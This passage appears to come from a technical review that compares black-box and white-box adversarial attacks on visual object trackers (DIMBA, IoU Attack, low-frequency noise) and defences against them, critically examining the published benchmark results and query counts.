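| Tracker | No attack | Random noise | IoU Attack | DIMBA | One-shot (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
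| SiamRPN++ (R) | 69.6 / 91.4 | 65.2 / 86.1 | 49.6 / 63.2 | 48.1 / 63.7 | 25.2 / 33.7 |
| SiamRPN++ (M) | 66.1 / 86.4 | 59.4 / 79.8 | 42.7 / 62.2 | 45.0 / 61.3 | 35.9 / 26.4 |
| DaSiamRPN | 65.8 / 86.5 | 63.9 / 81.2 | 53.2 / 64.8 | 56.7 / 63.1 | 37.6 / 29.7 |
| ADNet | 63.7 / 88.1 | 61.8 / 84.2 | 53.8 / 51.2 | 51.9 / 54.6 | 31.0 / 20.9 |
| TrTr | 71.5 / 92.8 | 68.3 / 87.9 | 56.3 / 68.7 | 54.2 / 67.7 | 41.9 / 45.9 |
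| PrDiMP50 | 69.5 / 89.7 | 66.0 / 87.2 | 46.5 / 70.9 | 44.5 / 70.0 | 28.1 / 38.1 |

DIMBA and IoU Attack do almost the same damage. Averaged over the six trackers, success is 50.1 per cent under DIMBA and 50.4 under IoU Attack, and precision is 63.4 and 63.5. DIMBA does more damage on both measures for only two trackers, TrTr and PrDiMP50, and the PrDiMP50 result is doubtful. On each of the other four trackers, each attack does more damage on one measure.

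DIMBA matches IoU Attack while changing one frame instead of nearly all of them, which is still an achievement if the noise was comparable. Random noise reduces success by only 14 to 32 per cent as much as DIMBA does, depending on the tracker. Yin and colleagues do not say whether they added the random noise to the first frame or throughout the video.

The white-box attack does far more damage, leaving the trackers with an average success of 33.3 per cent, so there is a much better first-frame perturbation than the one DIMBA's search finds. However, the table probably swaps the white-box success and precision for SiamRPN++ (M), because Chen and colleagues reported a success of 26.1 and a precision of 35.3, nearly the same two numbers in reverse order. Chen and colleagues also tested only Siamese trackers, and Yin and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the attack to the rest.

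PrDiMP50's result under IoU Attack is also odd. It loses 23 points of success, while Jia and colleagues measured a loss of 7.9 points for its predecessor, DiMP. On VOT2018, the two trackers lose similar shares of their EAO under IoU Attack (38 and 42 per cent), so PrDiMP50 isn't obviously more fragile. IoU Attack may have used more noise in the OTB100 comparison than in the original experiments.

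DIMBA is less effective on longer videos. It lowered the success of SiamRPN++ by 9.0 per cent on LaSOT and by 10.8 per cent on UAV123, a benchmark of drone videos. It is unclear whether these figures are points or shares of the original score, but either way they are well below the loss on OTB100, which was 21.6 points, or 31 per cent. The white-box attack remained effective on LaSOT, so long videos don't by themselves protect a tracker from an attacked first frame. DIMBA's discount may explain part of the difference, because it gives later frames so little weight in the search.

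### Results on VOT2018

When a tracker fails on VOT2018, the test software restarts it from a new frame, and DIMBA attacks that frame as well, so it can attack more than one frame per video. SiamRPN++ has a robustness value of 1.278 under DIMBA, which corresponds to roughly 270 failures. Adding the 60 original starts gives about 330 attacked frames, or 1.6 per cent of the benchmark.

| Tracker | EAO, no attack | EAO, random noise | EAO, IoU Attack | EAO, DIMBA | Robustness, IoU Attack | Robustness, DIMBA |
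|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (R) | 0.415 | 0.351 | 0.129 | 0.121 | 1.169 | 1.278 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.382 | 0.347 | 0.124 | 0.159 | 1.214 | 1.253 |
| PrDiMP50 | 0.442 | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.311 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| ADNet | 0.329 | 0.317 | 0.113 | 0.104 | 1.412 | 1.454 |
| TrTr | 0.493 | 0.488 | 0.336 | 0.343 | 0.227 | 0.193 |

IoU Attack gives the lower EAO on three of the five trackers. It also causes more failures on PrDiMP50 and TrTr, the two trackers that are hardest for both attacks to disrupt here. PrDiMP50 learns from later frames, which may help it recover from a bad start, but this can't fully explain the result because DIMBA did well against it on OTB100.

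In the DaSiamRPN row, DIMBA causes slightly more failures than IoU Attack and leaves a lower accuracy (48.7 per cent against 53.2), yet the tracker's EAO is higher under DIMBA. This is possible because EAO depends on when failures happen as well as how many there are, but a gap this large in the wrong direction could also be a mistake in the table.

### Does DIMBA need fewer queries?

Yin and colleagues present DIMBA as the more efficient attack. They give these average query counts for SiamRPN++ (R):

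| Benchmark | IoU Attack | DIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 81,460 | 43,295 |
| UAV123 | 129,802 | 108,901 |
| LaSOT | 228,570 | 186,285 |
| VOT2018 | 96,890 | 98,792 |

DIMBA reduces the number of queries by 47 per cent on OTB100 and by less than 20 per cent on UAV123 and LaSOT. It needs slightly more queries on VOT2018, probably because each restart requires a new search.

The IoU Attack column is hard to reconcile with the original paper by Jia and colleagues, which reports 21.2 queries per frame for SiamRPN++. At that rate, 81,460 queries would cover a video of about 3,840 frames. Videos in VOT2018-LT average 4,200 frames, and Jia and colleagues describe them as much longer than those in their other datasets, including OTB100, so an average of 3,840 frames for OTB100 is not believable.

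VOT2018 allows a more direct check, since its 60 videos have about 21,000 frames, or 350 each. At the original rate of about 21 queries per frame, IoU Attack should need around 7,400 queries per video. Yin and colleagues report 96,890, about 13 times as many. They may have run IoU Attack with many more tries per frame, or counted queries differently. If the original rate is right, IoU Attack needs far fewer queries than DIMBA on this benchmark.

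DIMBA's own query counts are also hard to interpret. Suppose that one query is a run of the tracker through the whole video, which is needed to compute A and R. In the supplement to SPARK, Guo and colleagues timed a SiamRPN tracker with a ResNet-50 backbone at 42.1 milliseconds per frame on OTB100. At that speed, one run through a 500-frame video takes 21 seconds, and 43,295 runs take more than ten days. Attacking one tracker on a benchmark of 100 such videos would take about 260 days on the four graphics cards that Yin and colleagues list.

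If a query means one frame, the whole attack on the same video would take about 30 minutes, which is practical. But 43,295 frames amount to only 87 runs through the video, and a single gradient estimate takes 100. The preprint's settings also allow up to 1,920 runs in the momentum generator alone (128 steps with 15 patterns each) and up to 120,000 sign tests in stage three.

Neither unit is consistent with both the settings and the hardware. The experiments may have scored candidates on short clips, or used far fewer candidates than the settings allow. Yin and colleagues also do not say whether the counts include training the patch-selection network, which requires running the tracker to calculate the reward for each patch the network clears.

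If a DIMBA query is a whole run of the tracker, DIMBA needs far more computation than IoU Attack, despite the claimed saving. On a 500-frame video, 43,295 runs would process more than 21 million frames, compared with 81,460 for IoU Attack even at the higher count. A fair comparison would count every frame the tracker processes. The attacker would also need a recording of the later frames before altering the first one, whereas IoU Attack can work through a video in order.

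## Diffusion-based starting noise and low-frequency search

IoU Attack and DIMBA both use many queries on noise that does little harm to the tracker. Two later methods try to reduce this waste. Diffusion Init starts a search like IoU Attack's in a better direction. Universal Low-frequency Noise searches only among smooth patterns, so it has far fewer directions to try.

### Starting noise from a diffusion model

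Every round of IoU Attack ends with a step towards the same heavy-noise image, so the final noise tends to point in that direction. If the tracker tolerates that kind of noise, the attack has to add more of it and may reach its limit before it succeeds. In *Diffusion Init*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) call the starting image pivotal to the attack's success and take its noise from a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

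A diffusion model learns to clean up noisy pictures. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes its two processes, forward and reverse, which work like this:

1. In the forward process, mix a photograph x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to get x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε. As t goes from 1 to T, the ratio α_t²/σ_t² falls, until x_T is practically pure noise.
2. Train a network ε_θ to predict the noise in x_t, by making ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖² as small as possible on average.
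3. In the reverse process, start from pure noise and remove a little of the predicted noise at each step, from t = T down to 1. A new picture remains at the end.

Wang and colleagues use noise from the diffusion model's reverse process, rather than the final image, as the direction of attack. The diffusion model is independent of the tracker, so preparing the noise takes computing time but requires no queries to the tracker or substitute for it.

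Wang and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise has a wide effect on transformer trackers, which exchange information across the whole image. This doesn't obviously favour Gaussian noise over the uniform noise in IoU Attack, which also covers the whole frame. A network adds up many pixel values at every layer, and sums of many independent random values have similar distributions whether each value is Gaussian or uniform. Jia and colleagues also found that the type of starting noise made little difference to the damage.

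Their stronger argument is that the diffusion model concentrates on the target region during the reverse process, so the noise affects the target more. An 80-by-60-pixel target covers only 0.5 per cent of the 1280-by-720 frame that IoU Attack perturbs. Moving the noise onto the target should therefore help a lot under an L2 limit, provided the diffusion model picks out the object that the tracker follows and not a more prominent one nearby.

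Wang and colleagues report that their attack does more damage than other leading methods across a range of trackers and several benchmarks. They also compared different ways of making the starting noise, and say the results support their choice. The most informative comparison would be with uniform noise confined to the target's box, which an attacker can produce without a diffusion model. If that worked as well, concentrating the noise on the target would explain the whole gain.

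Research on classifiers suggests how the two papers could both be right, even though they seem to disagree about how much the starting noise matters. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gaussian noise and a uniform pattern worked almost equally poorly as starting directions, while noise derived from the image's own frequencies worked much better. By analogy, replacing one kind of image-independent noise with another in IoU Attack would make little difference, but using noise that depends on the frame could make a large one. The frequency method also needs much less computation than a diffusion model, which runs its network once for each denoising step.

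*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses diffusion throughout the attack, running the search inside the reverse process and tailoring the resulting image to the victim model. However, it attacks classifiers, needs their confidence scores, and doesn't keep the perturbation within a fixed limit.

### SimBA tries one direction at a time

Universal Low-frequency Noise descends from SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, designed for classifiers that return confidence scores. The attack is short enough to fit in 20 lines of code:

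1. Prepare a set of directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another.
2. Pick an unused direction q at random, add εq to the image and query the classifier.
3. If its confidence in the correct label falls, keep the change. If not, try subtracting εq instead. If neither helps, drop the direction.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump query many directions before each step, whereas SimBA steps as soon as it finds a direction that helps, which takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Guo, Gardner and colleagues reason that if the decision boundary is close, the attacker doesn't have to choose the exact direction carefully.

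Because the directions are at right angles, steps can't cancel each other out, and the L2 norm of the noise after T steps of size ε is at most ε√T. With the step size of 0.2 used in the experiments, the norm is at most 2 after 100 steps and at most 4 after 400.

SimBA needs a number that shows whether each step helped. On a tracker, this can be the IoU between the new box and the clean prediction, but if the box doesn't move when a direction is tried with either sign, the attacker has used two queries and learned almost nothing.

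The simplest set of directions changes one colour value at a time. On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting such a direction lowered the model's confidence in 73 per cent of cases. Guo, Gardner and colleagues got 98 per cent with smooth waves that cover the whole image, which also lowered confidence faster.

### What low frequencies are and why they save queries

The waves come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It describes an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. For one colour channel X of d by d pixels, the strength of the wave with frequencies j₁ and j₂ is

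V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d]

where the sum covers all pixels (i₁, i₂) and the factors N keep the image's L2 norm unchanged. Small values of j give slow changes of brightness across the image, and large values give fine detail. An inverse transform turns the strengths back into pixels.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) makes low-frequency noise by drawing random strengths for the lowest fraction r of the frequencies in each direction, setting the rest to zero and applying the inverse transform. With r = 1/8 on a 224-by-224-pixel image, 28 × 28 frequencies remain in each of three colour channels. This cuts the search from 150,528 dimensions to 2,352, and the finest remaining wave repeats about every 17 pixels.

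Searching only low frequencies saves queries if those directions hold more than their proportional share of the squared gradient. Let g be the gradient of the score that the attacker wants to lower, and let p be the share of ‖g‖² that lies in the d′ low-frequency directions, out of d directions in all. The average squared slope is p‖g‖²/d′ along a low-frequency direction and ‖g‖²/d over all directions. The first is larger whenever p is larger than d′/d, which is 1/64 (1.6 per cent) when r is 1/8. If low frequencies held half of the squared gradient, a typical step along one of them would lower the score by nearly six times as much as a typical step among all directions.

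However, the best noise in the smaller space is larger than the best noise overall. Guo, Frank and Weinberger measured this by running Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on ResNet-50 with different limits on frequency. The last column of the table shows the typical change per colour value, calculated from their squared errors.

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Success rate | Typical change (grey levels) |
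|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

Restricting the search to low frequencies helps an attacker who has to guess, though it would hinder one with full knowledge of the model. Random noise fooled ResNet-50 most often at about r = 1/8, and least often when it used all frequencies. With low-frequency noise, Boundary Attack needed a median of about 1,000 queries to find an imperceptible change, a quarter as many as the ordinary version. *Guessing Smart* (2018) similarly replaces Boundary Attack's random steps with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics.

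The reduction for SimBA was smaller, with low-frequency waves lowering its median from 944 queries to 582. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the median fell from 7,038 to 4,854, but the low-frequency version failed on 2.5 per cent of images after 60,000 queries, while plain SimBA succeeded on all of them. For some images, the low frequencies may not contain a small enough change to fool the model.

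Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether low frequencies help only because there are fewer of them. They concluded that the low frequency itself matters, making perturbations significantly more effective against defended classifiers but not undefended ones. This fits the table, where an attacker with gradients needs more noise at low frequencies. We should therefore expect low-frequency search on an undefended tracker to save queries, but not to beat a good white-box attack at the same amount of noise.

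*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) concluded that the DCT is about the best fixed set of directions for a SimBA-style search. It extracted the main directions from a collection of adversarial perturbations and found them no better than the DCT, which sometimes did slightly better. Transformers may allow a narrower search because they process an image in patches. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) applies the DCT to each patch of 16 by 16 pixels and searches only the 3 by 3 lowest frequencies, about one value in 28.

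Low-frequency noise may also be especially effective against trackers, because it alters the frequencies they rely on most. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Detection Method Based on Tracking Performance Difference of Frequency Bands*, found that the low frequencies of a video contribute most to tracking, while the noise from ordinary attacks lies mainly in the middle and high frequencies.

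### Universal Low-frequency Noise

Hou, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking*, applied low-frequency search to trackers. Their attack prepares a set of orthogonal directions, samples noise from the low DCT frequencies, and queries the tracker to find which noise degrades tracking. They also use what they call a sampling–reconstruction strategy to reduce the number of queries. The attack needs no trained generator, unlike the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, and no later frames, unlike DIMBA.

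They tested it on SiamRPN++, DiMP, TrTr and GRM, a transformer tracker from 2023. These are the results on OTB100:

| Tracker | Success before | Success after | Precision before | Precision after | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.163 | 0.905 | 0.191 | 0.862 |
| DiMP | 0.671 | 0.257 | 0.869 | 0.360 | 0.877 |
| TrTr | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.887 | 0.219 | 0.867 |
| GRM | 0.701 | 0.165 | 0.908 | 0.226 | 0.853 |

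SiamRPN++ and DiMP lose far more here than under IoU Attack. SiamRPN++, TrTr and GRM all lose 77 per cent of their success and end up within 0.005 of one another, although their designs have little in common. They may have reached the lowest score that a tracker is likely to get after a correct start. In that case, the benchmark can't show which of the three resists the attack best.

The VOT results are similar. SiamRPN++ failed 1,247 times on VOT2018, compared with 250 times under IoU Attack and about 440 under the white-box attack by Yan and colleagues. The benchmark has about 21,000 frames, so SiamRPN++ failed about once every 17 frames and kept its target for only about 12 frames after each five-frame restart. GRM failed 1,607 times and kept its target for about eight frames after each restart. DiMP had the fewest failures, with 941, but it failed only 85 times under IoU Attack.

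The attack also works on long videos, where DIMBA lost much of its effect. On LaSOT, it cut the success of SiamRPN++ from 0.495 to 0.208 and that of GRM from 0.699 to 0.194. Precision fell even further, to 0.092 and 0.076. Fewer than one box in ten was within 20 pixels of the target's centre, yet the average IoU was still about 0.2, which suggests that many boxes overlapped the target but were badly placed or the wrong size.

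### How visible the noise is

All of these results have an SSIM between 0.84 and 0.88. It is hard to say how visible such noise is, but the standard SSIM formula gives a rough idea. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, an SSIM of 0.86 corresponds to a typical change of about 3 grey levels in a patch of uniform brightness, and about 12 in a textured patch whose own brightness typically varies by 20 levels.

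Smooth noise can be much larger for the same SSIM. Within a small patch, a very low-frequency wave is nearly a uniform shift in brightness, which SSIM hardly penalises. Raising a whole patch from a grey level of 120 to 140 leaves its SSIM at 0.99. At an SSIM of 0.86, a low-frequency attack may therefore have a larger L2 norm than IoU Attack. The small penalty may be reasonable, since viewers may also notice smooth changes less, but SSIM alone can't establish that two attacks used the same amount of noise.

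Hou and colleagues nevertheless rank their attack ahead of four others on SiamRPN++, in a table that gives no measure of distortion:

| Attack | Success | Precision | What the attacker has to prepare, according to Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.696 | 0.905 | – |
| SPARK | 0.629 | 0.878 | Nothing |
| IoU Attack | 0.499 | 0.644 | Nothing |
| Cooling-Shrinking Attack | 0.324 | 0.471 | A trained generator |
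| Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack | 0.236 | 0.327 | Noise trained in advance |
| Universal Low-frequency Noise | 0.163 | 0.191 | Nothing |

The success scores for SPARK, IoU Attack and the Cooling-Shrinking Attack match earlier published scores to the third decimal. Hou and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than rerun the attacks. If so, each attack kept its own noise limit, and the distortion wasn't equal across the attacks.

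The SPARK row is especially misleading because its success score matches the one Jia and colleagues measured with noise from a different tracker. SPARK did far more damage, with very little noise, when Guo, Xie and colleagues used the victim's own gradients. They attacked a different and probably weaker victim tracker, but their result makes it hard to claim that low-frequency noise does more damage than white-box attacks in general.

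The Cooling-Shrinking Attack is a fairer baseline. Unlike Yan and colleagues' generator, a query-based attack can adjust its noise to the tracker's outputs, so it could legitimately perform better. To show that it does, Hou and colleagues would have to run both attacks at the same L2 norm and SSIM.

The table also has no row for random low-frequency noise, which could account for much of the damage, as ordinary random noise did for IoU Attack.

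### In what sense the noise is universal

In this field, a "universal" perturbation is normally a single pattern that fools a network on most images, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues define it in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021). The attacker computes it once and adds it to each new image. The word has the same meaning in attacks on trackers. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) describes noise that an attacker can add to any video as it plays, and Nakka and Salzmann's pattern also works on every video. *Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking* (2022) uses the word to distinguish its method from the one-shot attack by Chen and colleagues, whose noise fits one target and hardly affects other videos.

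Universal Low-frequency Noise isn't universal in this sense if it searches for new noise by querying the tracker. Only the set of search directions stays the same from one video to the next. Hou and colleagues also stress that the attack works on four different types of tracker, but any attack that needs only queries does too.

The attack has a second mode, which may come closer to the usual meaning. It uses noise generated in advance instead of in real time, and takes less than half the time per frame. The pre-generated noise does less damage in the VOT test, where it left the four trackers with an EAO between 0.071 and 0.085, compared with 0.009 to 0.024 for real-time noise. But in a test on a laptop's graphics card, both modes gave nearly the same success score (0.211 and 0.212).

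An EAO of 0.077 for SiamRPN++ is also not far below the 0.084 that Yan and colleagues got on VOT2018 with strong impulse noise and no search. If the VOT editions match, the search in real-time mode contributes much more to the attack's effect than the pre-generated noise does. Adding the noise that the search finds on one video to other videos, without any new queries, would show whether the noise is universal.

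### Other attacks from 2024 to 2026

*Context-Guided Black-Box Attack for Visual Tracking* (Huang, Miao and colleagues, 2024) presents another black-box attack on trackers, but a black-box attack isn't necessarily box-only.

Most newer attacks on tracking rely on more than the predicted boxes. *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* (2025) uses the gradients of many trackers that the attacker owns to compute noise that should transfer to other trackers. It smooths the noise with a Gaussian filter, which also favours low frequencies. Two attacks from 2026 target multi-object trackers. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* sends gradients through the whole tracker, which requires access to its internals, and *Adversarial Tracking* uses the detector's confidence scores and class probabilities.

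Diffusion Init shares four of its five authors with a later sparse attack that changes only a few key pixels in the first frame. *Attack Intensity is Target-Related* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of noise needed to mislead a tracker depends strongly on the target's appearance, including its visual complexity. A noise limit that is generous for one target may therefore be too tight for another, which matters when comparing any two attacks.

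The most closely related recent decision-based attack is *DTP-Attack* (2026), which targets trajectory prediction, or forecasting where road users will go based on their past movements. It moves along a decision boundary much as Boundary Attack does. In 100 test scenarios it outperformed existing black-box methods, including score-based ones that use more of the victim model's output. The paper attributes this to the fixed physical limits those methods place on vehicle motion, which trap their search in poor solutions and which DTP-Attack does not impose. The result may therefore be due more to the freedom to make larger or stranger changes than to a better search. Running the score-based attacks without the physical limits would separate the two effects.

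## Transformer trackers and defences

Most of the trackers attacked in these papers date from 2018 to 2020, while the best current trackers are transformers. Published results conflict on whether box-only attacks work on transformers. *TrackPGD* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) describes transformer trackers in its abstract as "resilient to black-box attacks". However, *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* reports that two of them, TrTr and GRM, lost 77 per cent of their success score on OTB100.

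### IoU Attack on newer trackers

The most evidence comes from a reproducibility study by the group behind TrackPGD. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attacked seven trackers, three of them transformers, using the official code for every tracker and attack. TransT (2021) processes the template and search region separately and combines them near the end. MixFormer mixes them while extracting their features. ROMTrack (2023) also carries over information from the previous frame to keep up with changes in the target's appearance.

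The table gives the average overlap (mean IoU) on the 180 test videos of GOT-10k. The Cooling-Shrinking noise comes from a generator trained on SiamRPN++, so here it is a transferred attack. This attack does not apply to PrDiMP and DiMP.

| Tracker | Type | No attack | Cooling-Shrinking, transferred | IoU Attack | Loss under IoU Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | Transformer | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.597 | 18.1% |
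| TransT | Transformer | 0.723 | 0.679 | 0.532 | 26.4% |
| MixFormer | Transformer | 0.696 | 0.638 | 0.625 | 10.2% |
| PrDiMP | Updates its model | 0.645 | – | 0.585 | 9.3% |
| DiMP | Updates its model | 0.602 | – | 0.549 | 8.8% |
| SiamRPN | Siamese | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.364 | 10.3% |
| DaSiamRPN | Siamese | 0.389 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 17.7% |

The transformers lose 18 per cent of their overlap on average and the other four trackers lose 12 per cent, so the newer trackers are more fragile in relative terms. But they start from higher scores, and MixFormer under attack (0.625) still tracks better than DiMP without one (0.602). The study draws both conclusions in different places, and each is correct by its own measure. The score under attack would matter more to someone choosing a tracker.

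Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suggest that trackers that mix the template and search region more thoroughly are more robust. TransT fits this pattern, since it mixes them least and loses the most, but ROMTrack has the most elaborate mixing and loses nearly twice as large a share as MixFormer. Three trackers are too few to establish whether more thorough mixing improves robustness.

They also tested the effect of the noise limit by attacking ROMTrack on the drone videos of UAV123. Its success score was 69.7 per cent without an attack, 66.9 with a limit of 8,000, 65.5 with the original limit of 10,000, and 63.6 with a limit of 12,000. Raising the limit by half, from 8,000 to 12,000, more than doubled the loss. To save time, they allowed at most ten steps towards the heavy-noise image, a cap the original attack doesn't have. Some searches may have stopped before they reached the noise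 limit, which would make ROMTrack look more robust than it is.

### Gradient attacks do far more damage

The study used two white-box attacks, SPARK and RTAA. RTAA, published in 2020, pushes the tracker towards reversed labels and shifted boxes. Both attacks need a label and a box correction for every candidate, which TransT produces. TransT's overlap on GOT-10k fell from 0.723 to 0.137 under SPARK and 0.048 under RTAA, but only to 0.532 under IoU Attack.

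MixFormer and ROMTrack do not output candidates in this form, so the study could not run either attack on them. This doesn't mean that these trackers would resist a gradient attack written for them. One such attack, TrackPGD, computes its noise from the mask that some trackers also output to mark each pixel of the target. It cut the EAO of MixFormerM, a version of MixFormer that produces masks, from 0.59 to 0.02.

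Raising the noise limit did little to strengthen the white-box attacks. On UAV123, SPARK did almost the same damage to TransT at every limit from 2.55 to 40.8 grey levels, and RTAA became no more effective above a limit of about 10. In one video, SPARK left some frames almost unchanged but altered between 7 and 14 others so heavily that their SSIM fell below 0.5.

### How resilient is "resilient"?

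The results in the TrackPGD paper don't support a strong reading of its abstract. They come from VOT2022, which starts the tracker at several points in each video, about 50 frames apart. Robustness is the share of the video the tracker gets through before it fails, so higher is better, unlike in the older VOT measure.

When scored on their predicted masks, MixFormerM lost 39 per cent of its EAO under IoU Attack and OSTrackSTS, a version of OSTrack, lost 47 per cent. IoU Attack caused more failures on OSTrackSTS than TrackPGD did, cutting robustness from 0.87 to 0.60, while TrackPGD left it at 0.86. TrackPGD perturbs only the input to the network that predicts the mask, so the part that tracks the target still receives clean frames.

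The losses are smaller when the benchmark scores boxes instead of masks. In the reproducibility study, MixFormerM's EAO fell by 19 per cent on boxes, from 0.303 to 0.246. A separate network produces its masks, and noise can spoil that network's output even when the box is nearly right. TransT-SEG, a version of TransT that produces boxes and masks with a single network, lost 23 per cent on boxes and 33 per cent on masks. Its box accuracy rose under attack from 0.472 to 0.495, although its robustness fell from 0.772 to 0.569. Accuracy covers only the frames before a failure, so an earlier failure can remove difficult frames from the average.

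Noise transferred from another tracker can also substantially reduce a transformer tracker's performance. Jia and colleagues computed noise on SiamRPN++ and added it to videos for TransT, without querying TransT. On LaSOT, this lowered TransT's success from 0.654 to 0.435, while random noise of the same level lowered it to 0.560. Transformer trackers can therefore be called "resilient" to black-box attacks only in comparison with white-box attacks, which can reduce the same trackers' scores almost to zero.

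### Why the low-frequency attack looks so much stronger

A loss of 10 to 26 per cent is still far below the 77 per cent that Hou and colleagues report. Differences between trackers can't explain the gap, because two papers attacked the same tracker, TrTr, and it lost only 21 per cent of its success on OTB100 when Yin and colleagues ran IoU Attack on it.

Both experiments used one-pass evaluation on the same videos, so the evaluation protocol doesn't explain the difference either. A similar comparison is possible on UAV123, where two transformers had nearly the same clean score. ROMTrack lost at most 9 per cent of its success under IoU Attack, while GRM lost 74 per cent under low-frequency noise, falling from 0.701 to 0.184.

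The amount of noise is a more likely explanation, because smooth noise can be much larger than ordinary noise at the same SSIM. The ROMTrack experiment shows that IoU Attack's damage also grows quickly with its noise limit.

Damage on this scale is at least possible, since the white-box attack by Jia and colleagues reduced TransT's success on OTB100 from 0.689 to 0.164 while changing each colour value by at most 10 grey levels. TrTr and GRM ended up with almost the same scores under low-frequency noise, but a search that uses only the predicted boxes would probably need more noise to do this much damage.

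The low-frequency paper also reports a clean score that looks wrong. It gives GRM a success of 0.701 on UAV123 but a precision of 0.788, slightly below the 0.798 of SiamRPN++, whose success is only 0.605. ROMTrack, with nearly the same success as GRM, has a precision of 0.908 in the reproducibility study. GRM's low precision may be a copying error and doesn't affect the fall in success, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

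Results for IoU Attack vary across independent runs. The precision of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 fell to 64.4 per cent in the original paper and 63.2 in the DIMBA comparison, but only to 75.9 in a later study of defences. The time per frame varied even more, from 150 milliseconds in the low-frequency paper to 1,184 in the defence study. Different hardware could explain part of that gap, and the number of queries may also have differed. The results for low-frequency noise on TrTr and GRM come from a single paper.

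Evidence so far suggests that IoU Attack harms transformer trackers but usually doesn't make them useless. A stronger box-only attack probably exists, but its strength at a fixed, faint noise level is uncertain.

### Defences compared on one tracker

The weaker IoU Attack result comes from *LRR*, a defence study by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who developed the one-shot attack. They introduced a defence and tested it alongside several others on SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone. The table gives precision on OTB100 in per cent.

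| Defence | What it does | Clean video | Under IoU Attack | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.4 | 75.9 | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the tracker further on attacked images | 85.1 | 77.6 | None |
| JPEG compression at 90% quality | Discards fine detail | 90.1 | 77.1 | Not reported |
| Resizing to 90% and back | Discards fine detail | 86.5 | 80.3 | Not reported |
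| DiffPure, 1 step | Cleans the frame with a diffusion model | 87.9 | 78.5 | 146 ms |
| RTAA defence | Estimates the noise and subtracts it | 72.0 | 56.1 | 215 ms |
| DISCO | Repaints each pixel from its neighbours | 86.0 | 78.6 | Not reported |
| LRR | Repaints each pixel from neighbours in several frames | 87.8 | 85.3 | 39 ms |

Every defence reduces precision on clean video, which matters because most video isn't under attack. Only LRR recovers more than half of the 15.5 points lost to IoU Attack. The attack did much more damage in the original paper, so the defences in the table were tested against a comparatively weak version.

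### Training on attacked frames

Adversarial training is the standard defence for classifiers. The defender generates attacked images, labels them correctly and trains the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the noise. This training doesn't slow the tracker when it runs, but the defender has to retrain every tracker.

Chen and colleagues tried adversarial training with three sources of noise. On the ResNet-50 tracker, precision under IoU Attack rose by only 0.9 to 1.7 points, while precision on clean video fell by 6.3 to 9.6 points, so the training would lower overall precision unless nearly every video were under attack. A version of SiamRPN++ with the smaller MobileNetV2 backbone gained 4.8 points under IoU Attack when the training noise came from FGSM, a simple one-step gradient attack, but lost 7.6 points when the noise came from the Cooling-Shrinking generator.

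The version trained on Cooling-Shrinking noise resisted that kind of noise but little else. On the ResNet-50 tracker, it raised precision under the Cooling-Shrinking Attack from 47.2 to 80.9 per cent. All three sources of training noise were gradient-based or used a trained generator, so the training included no noise like that of IoU Attack. Training on IoU Attack noise would be a fairer test, but it would be slow because each attacked frame takes dozens of queries to make.

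### Subtracting estimated noise

The defence by Jia and colleagues, which the table lists as the RTAA defence, runs their white-box attack in reverse. It needs the tracker's gradients, which the defender has, and works on each frame as it arrives:

1. Assume that the last predicted box was right, and label the candidates near it as target and the others as background. Make a second set of labels that is deliberately wrong.
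2. Use the difference between the two sets to compute how an attacker would change the frame's pixels.
3. Subtract a small change in that direction, and repeat, with a total change of at most 5 grey levels per colour value.
4. Start the next frame from the noise estimate found on this one.

The defence by Jia and colleagues raised the success of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 from 0.038 to 0.413 against their own white-box attack. Adversarial training raised it to 0.268, Gaussian blurring to 0.340 and random colour changes to 0.183. The defence raised TransT's score from 0.164 to 0.384, a little over half of its clean score. Against IoU Attack, the gain was much smaller, from 0.499 to 0.538, which is a fifth of the success lost to the attack. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. IoU Attack doesn't follow the tracker's gradient, so there is little reason to expect a gradient-based estimate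 to match its noise.

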